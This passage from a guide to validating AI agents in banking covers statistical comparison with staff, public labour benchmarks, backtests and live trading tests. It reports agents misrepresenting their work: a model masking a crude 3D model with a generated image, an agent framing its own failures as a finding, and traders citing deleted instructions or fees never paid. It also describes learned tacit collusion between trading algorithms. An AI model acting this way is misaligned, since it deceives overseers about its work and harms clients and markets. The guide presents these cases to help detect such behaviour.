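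Staff may have information that never reaches the file. If they can telephone a borrower's employer and the agent cannot, the call might explain any difference in their results. The validator can give the agent notes of the calls to compare its judgement with that of staff, then repeat the comparison without the notes to see what would happen in practice. The time allowed for each request also affects the comparison. An employee with 40 requests in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the same employee spends an hour on each request during a test, the baseline will be better than the work borrowers actually get.

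The graders should not know whether a person or the agent made a decision, because some will trust a machine too much and others too little. The bank can remove names and put every decision into the same template, but the agent's emails may still be recognisable from their style. The validator can test the blinding by asking graders to guess who made each decision. If half of 200 decisions came from the agent and the graders guess correctly on more than about 57%, they can probably tell the difference. Using a language model as a grader adds another source of bias, because models tend to rate their own output more highly.

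Ahmadi Achachlouei has two validators, neither of whom helped to write the cases or build the system, score every output separately. A third person settles their disagreements. The original scores then show how far the two agree, usually as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader accepts 90% of 200 decisions and they agree on 170, or 85%. Two graders who each accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.17. If they agreed on 190, it would be 0.72. Ahmadi Achachlouei's pilot requires at least 0.60. Below that, the error rates measured for the employee and the agent are of little use.

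The scoring rules must also cover requests that the agent does not finish. Suppose it fails to complete 50 of 1,000 requests and makes mistakes on 30 of the others. Its error rate is 3.2% if the validator excludes the unfinished requests and 8% if they count as failures. Ahmadi Achachlouei counts them as failures and also penalises an agent for unnecessary requests and escalations. Otherwise, a hardship agent could avoid every error by referring every request to staff.

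### What public comparisons have found

The Remote Labor Index compares agents with paid professionals on freelance projects, including architectural plans, data analysis and animated advertisements. Human evaluators judge the agent's work against what the professional delivered. The index reports the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

That share has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to October 2025 and July 2026, though he gives the second as 16.1%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.2's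 predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%. A bank that rejected an agent because of last year's comparison with humans should therefore be ready to repeat the comparison.

A score of 41.3% is closer to human performance than it looks, because a typical professional would score about 50%. If two equally good professionals did every project and there were no ties, each would win half the time. But a professional who narrowly loses has usually still produced usable work, while an agent that loses may have produced something no client would accept. The index does not distinguish between these two kinds of loss. A bank could do so by having a second employee handle the same cases and grading both employees' decisions along with the agent's.

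The set-up also affects the score. For its summer results, the Center for AI Safety allowed each agent up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent reviewed each draft and sent it back for improvement. A bank that runs the same model with less time and no critic should expect worse results. The agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, so the bank also cannot assume that short jobs are safe.

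The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its pass rates for these newer models were two to three times the human ones, which exaggerated their progress over the earlier models. The same bias can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent.

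One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. Similarly, a judge that reads the hardship agent's email but never opens the loan system would accept a polite and accurate description of a schedule that the agent failed to enter.

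Epoch AI's tests are smaller but closer to what an employer would do. In the October round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

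Epoch scored the results against the requirements it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on text length that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who made that mistake would have to redo the work, even if the report met many other requirements.

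In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A supplier's general ranking is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the job itself. Averages can also hide what an agent is already good at, so a bank should report results by type of request. For example, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

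GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, publishes scores on the public tasks next to scores on its own extended set:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
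| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the extended set. Mercor's tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public tasks. Either way, a high public score is weak evidence about work the model has not seen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who produce a rival benchmark, also criticise GDPval in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. An average over 44 occupations may also be far from the result for the occupation the validator is concerned with.

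None of these benchmarks compares an agent with a bank's own employees on the bank's own cases, and public studies of that kind are scarce. A bank will usually have to build its own baseline from confidential cases, which have the advantage that no supplier has trained on them.

### Agreeing with staff and achieving better outcomes

The easiest baseline to obtain is employees' past decisions. But a high rate of agreement with staff can hide very different error rates. Suppose each of 1,000 requests has two possible decisions, staff got 60 wrong, and the agent disagrees with them on 60. If those are the same 60 requests, the agent was right every time. If they are 60 different requests, the agent made all 60 of the staff's mistakes and 60 others, for an error rate of 12%. In both cases it agrees with staff 94% of the time. The validator therefore needs experts to decide the right answer, at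 least for every case where the agent and staff disagree and for a sample of those where they agree.

Experts can settle whether a postponement followed the policy, but only later events can show whether an applicant would have repaid a loan. The bank sees those events only for the people it lent to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determined which cases have a known result.

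Suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank then runs an agent on the same applications. The agent also approves 700: 600 whom the officers approved and 100 whom they rejected. Of the 600, 24 defaulted. The agent's default rate appears to be 4%, against 5% for the officers, but the bank has no results for the other 100.

| Default rate among the 100 the officers rejected | Agent's total defaults | Agent's default rate |
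|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28 | 4.0% |
| 11% | 35 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 44 | 6.3% |

If more than 11 of the 100 applicants would have defaulted, the agent is worse than the officers. The bank cannot assume that these 100 resemble the approved applicants with similar files, because an officer may have rejected someone after a worrying telephone call that the file doesn't mention.

The bank has several partial remedies. It can look up how the rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those lenders also chose whom to accept. It can approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and follow them, if the law permits this and the bank is willing to bear the losses. It can also use differences between officers, a method called contraction.

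Contraction works only if applications reach the officers at random. Suppose lenient officers approve 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, while strict officers approve 6,500 of another 10,000, and 260 of those 6,500 default. The agent ranks the lenient officers' 8,000 approved applicants by risk and rejects the riskiest 1,500, leaving 6,500. If 195 of those default, the agent has chosen better than the strict officers at the same approval rate. The bank knows whether each applicant the agent kept defaulted, because the agent chose only among people who had received loans. But the method cannot show whether the agent would be right to approve applicants whom even the lenient officers rejected.

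### Testing that an agent is no worse than staff

A lending department may accept an agent that is faster and cheaper than its staff as long as the agent's decisions are not appreciably worse. The validator can check this with a non-inferiority test, which compares the difference in error rates with a margin that the bank sets in advance.

Suppose a British lender assigns 2,000 hardship requests at random, half to its staff and half to an agent. Staff make errors in 6% of their 1,000 cases and the agent in 5% of its 1,000. The lender has decided that it will accept an agent whose error rate is at most 2 percentage points higher than that of its staff. The 95% interval for the difference is

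(*p*ₐ − *p*ₛ) ± 1.96√(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)/*n*ₐ + *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)/*n*ₛ)

where *p* is an error rate, *n* is a number of cases, and the subscripts stand for the agent and staff. With 0.05 and 0.06 the difference is −1 point and the margin of error is 2 points, so the interval runs from about −3 to +1. Its upper end is below +2, and the agent passes. But the interval includes zero, so the test has not shown that the agent is better than staff, and the lending department should not describe it that way.

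A smaller test would not help the agent pass. With only 100 cases each and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −7 to +5 points, well past the margin.

Giving staff and the agent the same 1,000 cases could make the result more precise. If both erred on the same 3% of cases, the interval would narrow to between −2.4 and +0.4 points.

The margin is a business decision about how much harm to accept, and it cannot be derived from statistics alone. At 1,000 requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 20 more wrong outcomes a month. The second line should agree to the margin, and the lender should compare every new version of the agent with staff. If it compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a further 2 points each time, three updates could raise the error rate from 6% to 12% even though every version passed its test.

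### Weighting errors by their cost

An error rate counts every mistake equally, however serious it is. Suppose each staff error costs the British lender £200 to put right. Most of the agent's errors also cost £200, but one in 50 costs £20,000, perhaps because a borrower it wrongly refused defaults and sues.

| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 60 | 50 |
| Errors costing £200 | 60 | 49 |
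| Errors costing £20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total cost | £12,000 | £29,800 |
| Expected cost per case | £12 | about £30 |

The agent makes fewer errors and passes the non-inferiority test, but its errors cost the lender two and a half times as much. The graders should therefore record whether each decision contains an error, and how serious the error is, before they learn who made the decision.

Graders also have to look for what an answer omits. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a case in which a client who has moved out of her flat asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that both dates would meet the residence condition for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain. A grader who checked only that answer would have found no error, but the agent did not tell her that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August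 2027. If the sale slipped past that date and the gain were taxed at 15%, the omission could cost her as much as $37,500.

The cost figures in the table are much less certain than the error rates. The agent's cost figure depends on a single case. If an agent makes one £20,000 error per 1,000 cases on average, 37% of tests of this size will contain none, and the agent will then appear to cost about £10 per case, less than the staff. The staff's figure is uncertain too. Even with no severe errors in 1,000 cases, their true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would add £60 per case. The lender can narrow that range with years of complaints and loss records, but it has no such history for a new agent.

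More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem quickly. At these costs, the agent is cheaper than staff only if it makes a severe error in fewer than about one case in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, the lender would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error. Tests aimed at the most dangerous situations can find severe errors sooner, but they can't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary work.

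The lender can also reduce the cost of the worst errors. If it could limit the loss from any single decision to £2,000, for example by having staff approve refusals on larger loans, the agent's expected cost would fall from about £30 to £11.80 per case, slightly below the £12 for staff. The £11.80 excludes the cost of the extra approvals and depends on staff catching the errors that would cost more than £2,000.

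## Comparing an agent with market outcomes

A postponed loan payment has no market price, so the hardship agent's validator has to rely on staff and experts for a benchmark. If an agent invests, trades or values securities, a validator can compare its results with market prices, which change every few seconds. These prices are easy to collect, and nobody at the bank controls them. But market results involve so much luck that several good months are almost no evidence of skill.

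### Four kinds of market comparison

Suppose a bank's asset management arm has an agent that invests $10 million in large US shares. Last year it returned 15%, while a share index returned 12%. The agent may simply have taken more risk than the index. The usual correction is

*R*ₛ − *R*_f = *α* + *β*(*R*ₘ − *R*_f) + *ε*

where *R*ₛ is the agent's return, *R*ₘ the market's and *R*_f the return on cash. Beta (*β*) measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, alpha (*α*) is the average return that this exposure does not explain, and *ε* is noise. If cash returned 4% and the agent's beta was 1.5, market exposure alone would have returned 16% (4 + 1.5 × 8). The agent's alpha was therefore −1 percentage point, even though it beat the index by 3.

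An agent that carries out orders needs a different benchmark, the market price when the order arrived. Suppose a fund manager tells it to buy 50,000 shares when the price is $40.00. It buys 30,000 at an average of $40.06, then stops as the price climbs to $40.50. The shares it bought cost $1,800 more than they would have at the arrival price. The other 20,000 would now cost $10,000 more, so the full cost is $11,800. A validator who counted only the completed purchases would reward the agent for leaving difficult orders unfinished.

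For forecasts, the benchmark can be a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the agent forecast 20%, the market forecast 30% and the event didn't happen, the agent scores 0.04 and the market 0.09. One question proves little, since a reckless forecast of 0% would have scored best. The validator needs hundreds of questions with known answers, and must hide the market price from the agent, which could otherwise copy it.

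Validators can compare the agent's valuations with later trades. If the agent values a bond at $97 and it trades at $95 two days later, while similar bonds fall 1%, the agent's error is about $1 after allowing for that fall. This check is impossible for bonds that never trade, which are usually the hardest to value. The bank faced the same problem with loan applicants it had rejected.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

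A bad decision can produce good results for a long time. Suppose an agent sells other investors insurance against a market crash. It gains 1% in 98 months out of 100 and loses 60% in each of the other two, so on average it loses 0.22% a month. But in any given year it has a 78% chance of avoiding a crash and reporting a 12.7% gain. Good decisions can also lose money, for example if a company's factory burns down the day after the agent buys its shares. The validator therefore has to judge decisions by what the agent could have known at the time, and needs a long record before giving much weight to returns.

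How long depends on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of those returns:

*SR* = (*R̄*ₛ − *R*_f) / *σ*

An agent that beats cash by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over *T* years, the standard error of its average annual return is *σ*/√*T*, so the number of standard errors by which it beats cash is

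*t* ≈ *SR* × √*T*

Statisticians usually want a *t* of about 2 before they rule out luck. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an even chance of reaching that after about four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 after about 16. For an 80% chance, the first agent needs about eight years and the second about 31. Daily returns do not shorten the wait, because a day's return is much noisier relative to its average than a year's. To test whether an agent beats an index instead of cash, the validator can apply the same formula to the difference between the two returns. Few agents will run on the same language model for four years because, as Han found, a supplier may release a new version every two months.

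Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose the developers try 100 versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one with the best results. If all 100 are worthless and their results are independent, the best result will still be about 2.5 standard errors above zero on average. With one year of data, that is a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this:

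*DSR* = Φ[(*SR* − *SR*₀)√(*n* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*₃*SR* + ¼(*γ*₄ − 1)*SR*²)]

*n* is the number of returns, *SR* is the ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), and *SR*₀ is the ratio that the best of the worthless strategies would reach on average. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The skewness *γ*₃ and kurtosis *γ*₄ adjust for lopsided and extreme returns, such as those of the agent that sells crash insurance.

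Suppose the best of the 100 versions has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years. The standard error over that period is 0.5, so *t* is 3, which would look conclusive if only one version had been tested. With 100 versions, the best could be expected to reach about 1.25 by luck alone. The agent's ratio is only half a standard error above that, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.69. A reviewer would normally want at least 0.95, which would require an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.1.

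The correction works only if the bank knows how many versions the developers tried, including those they quickly abandoned. The validator should ask for a log of every trial from the start. If 100 versions differ by only a few words, they produce similar trades and count as fewer than 100 independent attempts. The validator also needs each version's returns to estimate how many.

A validator can estimate how much luck affects a test by running identical copies of an agent. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two large groups of cryptocurrency trading agents that their own laboratory, DXRG, built and ran. Agents with identical instructions still produced results that differed by about $3,500. In one case, shifting an agent's start time by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. When comparing two designs,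 a validator can ignore any difference smaller than the difference between identical copies.

### Historical backtests

A backtest replays past prices and news to an agent and records what it would have earned. It is fast and can cover crises that happened before the agent existed. But if the agent uses a language model, the model's training data may include what happened next. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, found that GPT-5 could correctly describe the trend in Apple's share price in 2021 without searching for it. An agent with that knowledge could buy Apple in a backtest of 2021 and give reasons that look like analysis.

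The best remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training data end. That may leave just a few months, and the test period has to move forward with every new model. Chen and colleagues chose March to June 2025 because it came after the training data of the models they tested, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include it. Some researchers hide company names instead, although a model might still recognise a famous company from the news about it. The validator can also ask the model, without giving it any tools, how particular shares moved on particular dates. If it answers better than chance, the backtest is contaminated.

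A poor result in a contaminated backtest can still count against an agent, because training data from the test period should have improved its performance. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, which reports the longest test so far. They ran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on US share prices from 2004 to 2024 and deducted a broker's normal commission.

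They first repeated a six-month test from 2022 and 2023 that had made such agents look good. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares. In the rerun, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. The original tests also covered only a few famous companies. Anyone who picks Tesla and Amazon for a test today already knows that they did well and leaves out companies that failed, which is called survivorship bias. If ten of 100 companies go bankrupt and the other 90 gain 10%, a test on the survivors shows a 10% gain, but an investor who put equal amounts into all 100 lost 1%.

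Li and colleagues therefore took the S&P 500's members as they were at the start of each test period, including companies that later left the stock market. With five companies drawn at random, buying and holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, against 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. Buy-and-hold was significantly better than both. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent had the highest return, 14% a year, but it took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for buy-and-hold. Its alpha of 6.6% was not statistically significant even over this long period (*p* = 0.35).

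The agents also did worse than buy-and-hold both in years when the index rose by at least 20% and in years when it fell by at least that much. Li and colleagues conclude that they are too cautious in good markets and too aggressive in bad ones. The conclusion about bad markets probably rests on a single year, 2008, so it is weaker than it sounds. Both agents also ran on models that are now old.

The validator should also reserve a continuous later period that the developers have never seen, because testing on randomly chosen days can inflate an agent's scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports a test of agents that ranked futures contracts by expected performance. On randomly chosen days, their rank correlation scores were more than 0.2 higher than on a private test in 26 of 28 runs. Testing in chronological order narrowed the gap.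 A random day in March often falls between two days the developers have already used, and the same news may have moved prices on all three.

A backtest can also leave out trading costs. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week, at a cost of 0.1% for each sale and each purchase, spends 10.4% of the portfolio's value a year on trading. A backtest also cannot show market impact, the effect of the agent's own orders on the price. Chen and colleagues ignored both in *StockBench*, which matters less for $100,000 invested in 20 large American companies than it would for a real fund.

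Over their 82 trading days, buy-and-hold returned 0.4% and the best model 2.5%. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but in the results table eight of the 13 earned more. Neither result supports a firm conclusion. Kimi-K2 beat buy-and-hold by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but its own returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs on the same data. The choice of months mattered even more. All the agents did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April 2025, when shares fell, and better from May to August, when shares rose. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place in the first period to first in the second.

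A bank could avoid some of the variation between runs by having the language model write a trading strategy as code and then freezing the code. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) tests models this way, running the code they write on several assets and in different market conditions. The validator can then review the code like any other quantitative model, and the same prices always lead to the same trades. A model can write 100 strategies in an afternoon, however, so the problem of selection remains.

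### Simulated trading on live prices

The next stage is shadow running, in which the agent trades imaginary money at current prices. The model cannot have been trained on future news, so there is no leakage. But the test takes as long as the period it covers, and most researchers stop after a month or two.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every model made money trading 15 large American shares, with gains from 1.8% to 6.3%. The results include no index return, so they do not show whether any model beat the market. GPT-4.1 came first with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.64, but over 50 days that amounts to a *t*-statistic of only 1.2.

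The same models also traded ten contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, and 17 of the 21 lost money. The worst lost 58%. Since the test charged no trading costs, the losses came from the agents' choices or from bad luck. The 21 results are not independent, because similar agents can lose money on the same wrong idea. On 13 October, for example, most of the agents switched from betting against a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine to betting on one, and did not profit from it. Several contracts were bets on whether something would happen "in 2025", so their outcomes were still unknown when the test ended. The results therefore show whether the agents anticipated changes in price. To check whether an agent's probabilities are accurate, a bank would still have to calculate Brier scores on settled questions.

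Yu and colleagues tried to rule out random guessing by delaying the agents' decisions. If an agent responds to real information, holding the portfolio it chose several days earlier should reduce its returns. On Polymarket, delay reduced returns by about 2 percentage points on average. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points. The test is a good one, and any bank can repeat it on stored decisions without risk. But 2 points is a small difference in a market where some agents lost half their money in ten weeks, so it is weak evidence that the agents do not act at random.

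Later simulations have reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each agent $10,000 in simulated money to trade American shares every hour from November 2025, and found that being able to explain finance did not guarantee profitable trading. A validator who asks an agent about its investment strategy may therefore learn little about how it will trade.

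Simulated orders also tend to make an agent's results look better than they would be in a real market. Most of the trades in Barton and colleagues' second group used imaginary money. The software filled every order, however large, at the current price and never charged the funding fees that real traders pay to keep such positions open. It also closed positions that had run out of collateral about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so an agent that kept its position through a sharp fall in the simulation might have lost it in the real market.

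### Small positions with real money

Real trades show actual costs, delays and rejected orders, but small trades do not show how much large ones would move the price. By a common rule of thumb, price impact grows with the square root of an order's size, so if a $100,000 order moves the price by 0.01%, a $10 million order moves it by about 0.1%. The bank should therefore raise the agent's limits in steps and measure trading costs at each one.

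The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1. In its first season, six models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency futures for 17 days in October and November 2025, with the same instructions and data. They could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their own money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* also reports that only these two made money, but puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss at 42% instead of 31%. A validator would need to resolve this difference from the exchange's records before using the figures. The organisers did not compare the models' returns with those from holding bitcoin over the same 17 days.

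Season 1.5 followed in late November, with eight models trading tokens that track American technology shares. Each model had $10,000 in each of four modes. Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of their combined $320,000. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 35% in a mode where the models could see their rivals' rankings. It gained 12% across all four modes. Qwen, which had won the first season with only 43 trades, made 1,418 trades in the mode that showed rankings. According to Sina, a second full season had not begun by late November 2026. Of 11 similar contests that the research group Flat Circle tracks, only two have a positive median return.

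Barton and colleagues' first group was much larger, with 3,505 accounts. For 21 days in February and March 2026, these accounts traded with their users' own money in 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on popularity. The median account ended with 49% of its stake, and 16% made a profit. The contest charged 2.3% for every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so even a sensible investor might have lost money. In total, users withdrew 92% of the money they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably did much better than the typical one.

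The second group ran from June 2026 and had a human benchmark. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for private traders on the same exchange. This comparison is very short, and it may be too harsh on the agents because the traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which probably favours successful ones.

*LiveMACE* (2026) traded with simulated money for about a month in April and May 2026. The table shows how good an agent would have to be for tests of these lengths to distinguish its skill from luck.

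| Test | Length | Money | Compared with | True Sharpe ratio needed for *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 years | Historical simulation | Buy-and-hold | 0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues | 82 trading days | $100,000, simulated | Buy-and-hold | 3.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 trading days | Simulated | Other models | 4.5 |
| Barton and colleagues, second group | 69 days | Mostly simulated | Private traders | 4.6 |
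| *LiveMACE* | 30 days | Simulated | Other models | 7.0 |
| Barton and colleagues, first group | 21 days | Real | No benchmark | 8.3 |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | $10,000 each, real | Other models | 9.3 |

A fund that sustained a ratio of 1 for a decade would be exceptional. Only Li and colleagues' test was long enough to detect ordinary skill, and because it was a backtest with possible leakage, it could justify rejecting an agent but not approving one. Adding agents to a short test helps less than it seems to, because they all trade in the same market on the same days. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

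It is also unclear whether a better model would help. A June 2026 test replayed 416 real trading situations to three leading models and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions, though the models differed in consistency. When forced to choose a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeated runs in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The steadier choices did not earn more, so behavioural stability does not indicate skill.

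### Behaviour that a short test can measure

A month is too short to judge an agent by its returns, but the agent may make thousands of decisions in that time. The validator can learn much more from how the agent took risks, how often it traded and whether it followed its instructions.

Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak, as a share of the peak. A portfolio that grows from $10 million to $12 million and then falls to $9 million has a drawdown of 25%. In *StockBench*, all the agents had smaller drawdowns than buy-and-hold, and Chen and colleagues regard this as good risk management. But the agents started with only cash, while buy-and-hold invested everything on the first day. If buy-and-hold had kept a quarter of its money in cash, its drawdown would have been about 11.4% instead of 15.2%, close to the best agent's 11.2%. The validator should compare the agent with a mix of the index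 and cash with the same average exposure.

The validator can also check whether the agent takes smaller positions when prices are more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions from their second group into six bands by volatility. The median agent borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times its own money in every band, although the most volatile band was almost six times as volatile as the calmest. Between the calmest band and the most volatile, the share of positions that the exchange forcibly closed rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Telling agents to calculate how far the price could fall before a forced closure did not help, and they often did the calculation and then took the same position. The users' settings mattered more, and one combination accounted for 11% of positions and 62% of forced closures. The inventory entry for a trading agent should therefore include these settings,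 and the validator should test the riskiest combination that a user can select.

Validators should measure the agent's use of limits separately. Suppose the agent may hold up to $500,000 of any one share. If its largest holding is above $475,000 on 200 of 250 days, the limit in effect determines the size of its positions, and raising it would probably increase the risk at once. (The tests of controls cover whether the software enforces the limit.) *LiveMACE* scored rule-following separately from skill with tools, on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest for tools, at 0.89, but only fourth of the five models for following rules, at 0.63. The overall rankings in *LiveMACE* by return and by tool use also often disagreed.

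High turnover can be a sign that an agent is reacting to noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, FinMem spent five to nine times as large a share of its money on commissions as FinAgent, and its alpha was negative wherever they measured it. The validator should set a normal range for the number of trades, because a sudden rise adds costs even if the agent's forecasts are good. Nof1 found that small changes in the wording of its instructions greatly changed how often models traded, which way they bet and how much they risked, so the validator should measure turnover again after every edit to the instructions.

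The validator can test the agent's exits by comparing them with a fixed rule. In Barton and colleagues' second group, 43% of positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but about half of those closed at a loss. A rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, though not enough to make the agents profitable. As with the hardship agent, the bank may find that simple software does part of the job better than a language model.

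An agent's stated reasons need checking against the record. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited the deleted text three weeks later. Other agents reported income from fees that the simulation never paid. The validator can compare every fact in an agent's explanation with the data the agent received, and check whether the explanation cites instructions that no longer exist.

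An agent's choices may also be influenced by something it never states. In Barton and colleagues' study, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not on the list. A validator can repeat this test by changing the number or order of assets on the list while keeping all prices the same. If the trades change, the agent's investment strategy depends partly on how the information is laid out.

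### Similar trades and collusion

Using ten trading agents instead of one reduces a bank's risk much less when their returns are correlated. If each agent has a volatility of 20% and their returns are independent, an equal mixture of the ten has a volatility of 6.3%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the mixture's volatility is 14.8%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 14.1%. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt. A fault in that model affects all the agents, and adding more of them does not reduce its effect.

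The validator can measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of holdings two portfolios have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two agents each hold ten shares and have six in common, the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Among Barton and colleagues' memecoin accounts, the average index rose from 0.30 to 0.47 in 21 days. With only 12 coins to choose from, two random portfolios of four coins would score about 0.22 on average. But chance cannot explain why 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. All of them ran on the same model and received similar information.

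A bank cannot see its competitors' portfolios, but it can check how its own agents respond to the same news. It can also build simple agents on several widely used models, give them public data and compare their trades with its own agent's. If the agents mostly buy the same shares on the same day, other firms may well be doing so too. Timing matters as much as holdings, because prices move when many investors trade at once. The validator should count how often the agents trade in the same direction within an hour, then compare that with how often they would do so if their trading times were randomly shuffled.

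If similarity is high, the validator should run a stress test. Suppose the agent holds $20 million of a share that trades $50 million a day, and the bank assumes it can sell up to 10% of each day's volume without moving the price much. It needs four days to sell. If three other funds with equal holdings sell at the same time and all four share that 10%, they need 16 days. The validator can then estimate the loss if prices fall throughout the sale. Aldridge and Krawciw cite August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large funds caused losses at others with similar portfolios but no formal connection to them. In their simulation of two agents, crowding raised the risk of a joint drawdown from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so a bank should apply the method to its own data.

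Agents might also learn to keep prices unfair without being told to. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms learned by trial and error to earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement or communication. Some used price triggers to punish a rival that competed too hard. These were simulations of algorithms that learn from rewards, and a language model with fixed weights may behave differently. But a validator who looks only for messages between agents would miss this kind of collusion.

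A bank can use copies of its own agent to test for coordination. Suppose two copies quote prices to buy and sell a bond in a simulated market, where the difference between the two prices is their profit. If competition should bring the difference down to 2 cents but the copies settle at 5, the validator forces one of them to quote 2 cents for a single round. A competitive rival should match the lower quote or lose the business. If the other copy instead cuts its quote to 1 cent for ten rounds and both then return to 5, it may be punishing competition. The validator should repeat the test with more copies and with agents built on other models, because two identical agents coordinate most easily. But the test covers only rivals that the bank can build. Only an exchange or a supervisor can check whether the bank's agent coordinates with those of other firms, since they can see both sides' orders.

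## Testing the controls on autonomy and delegation

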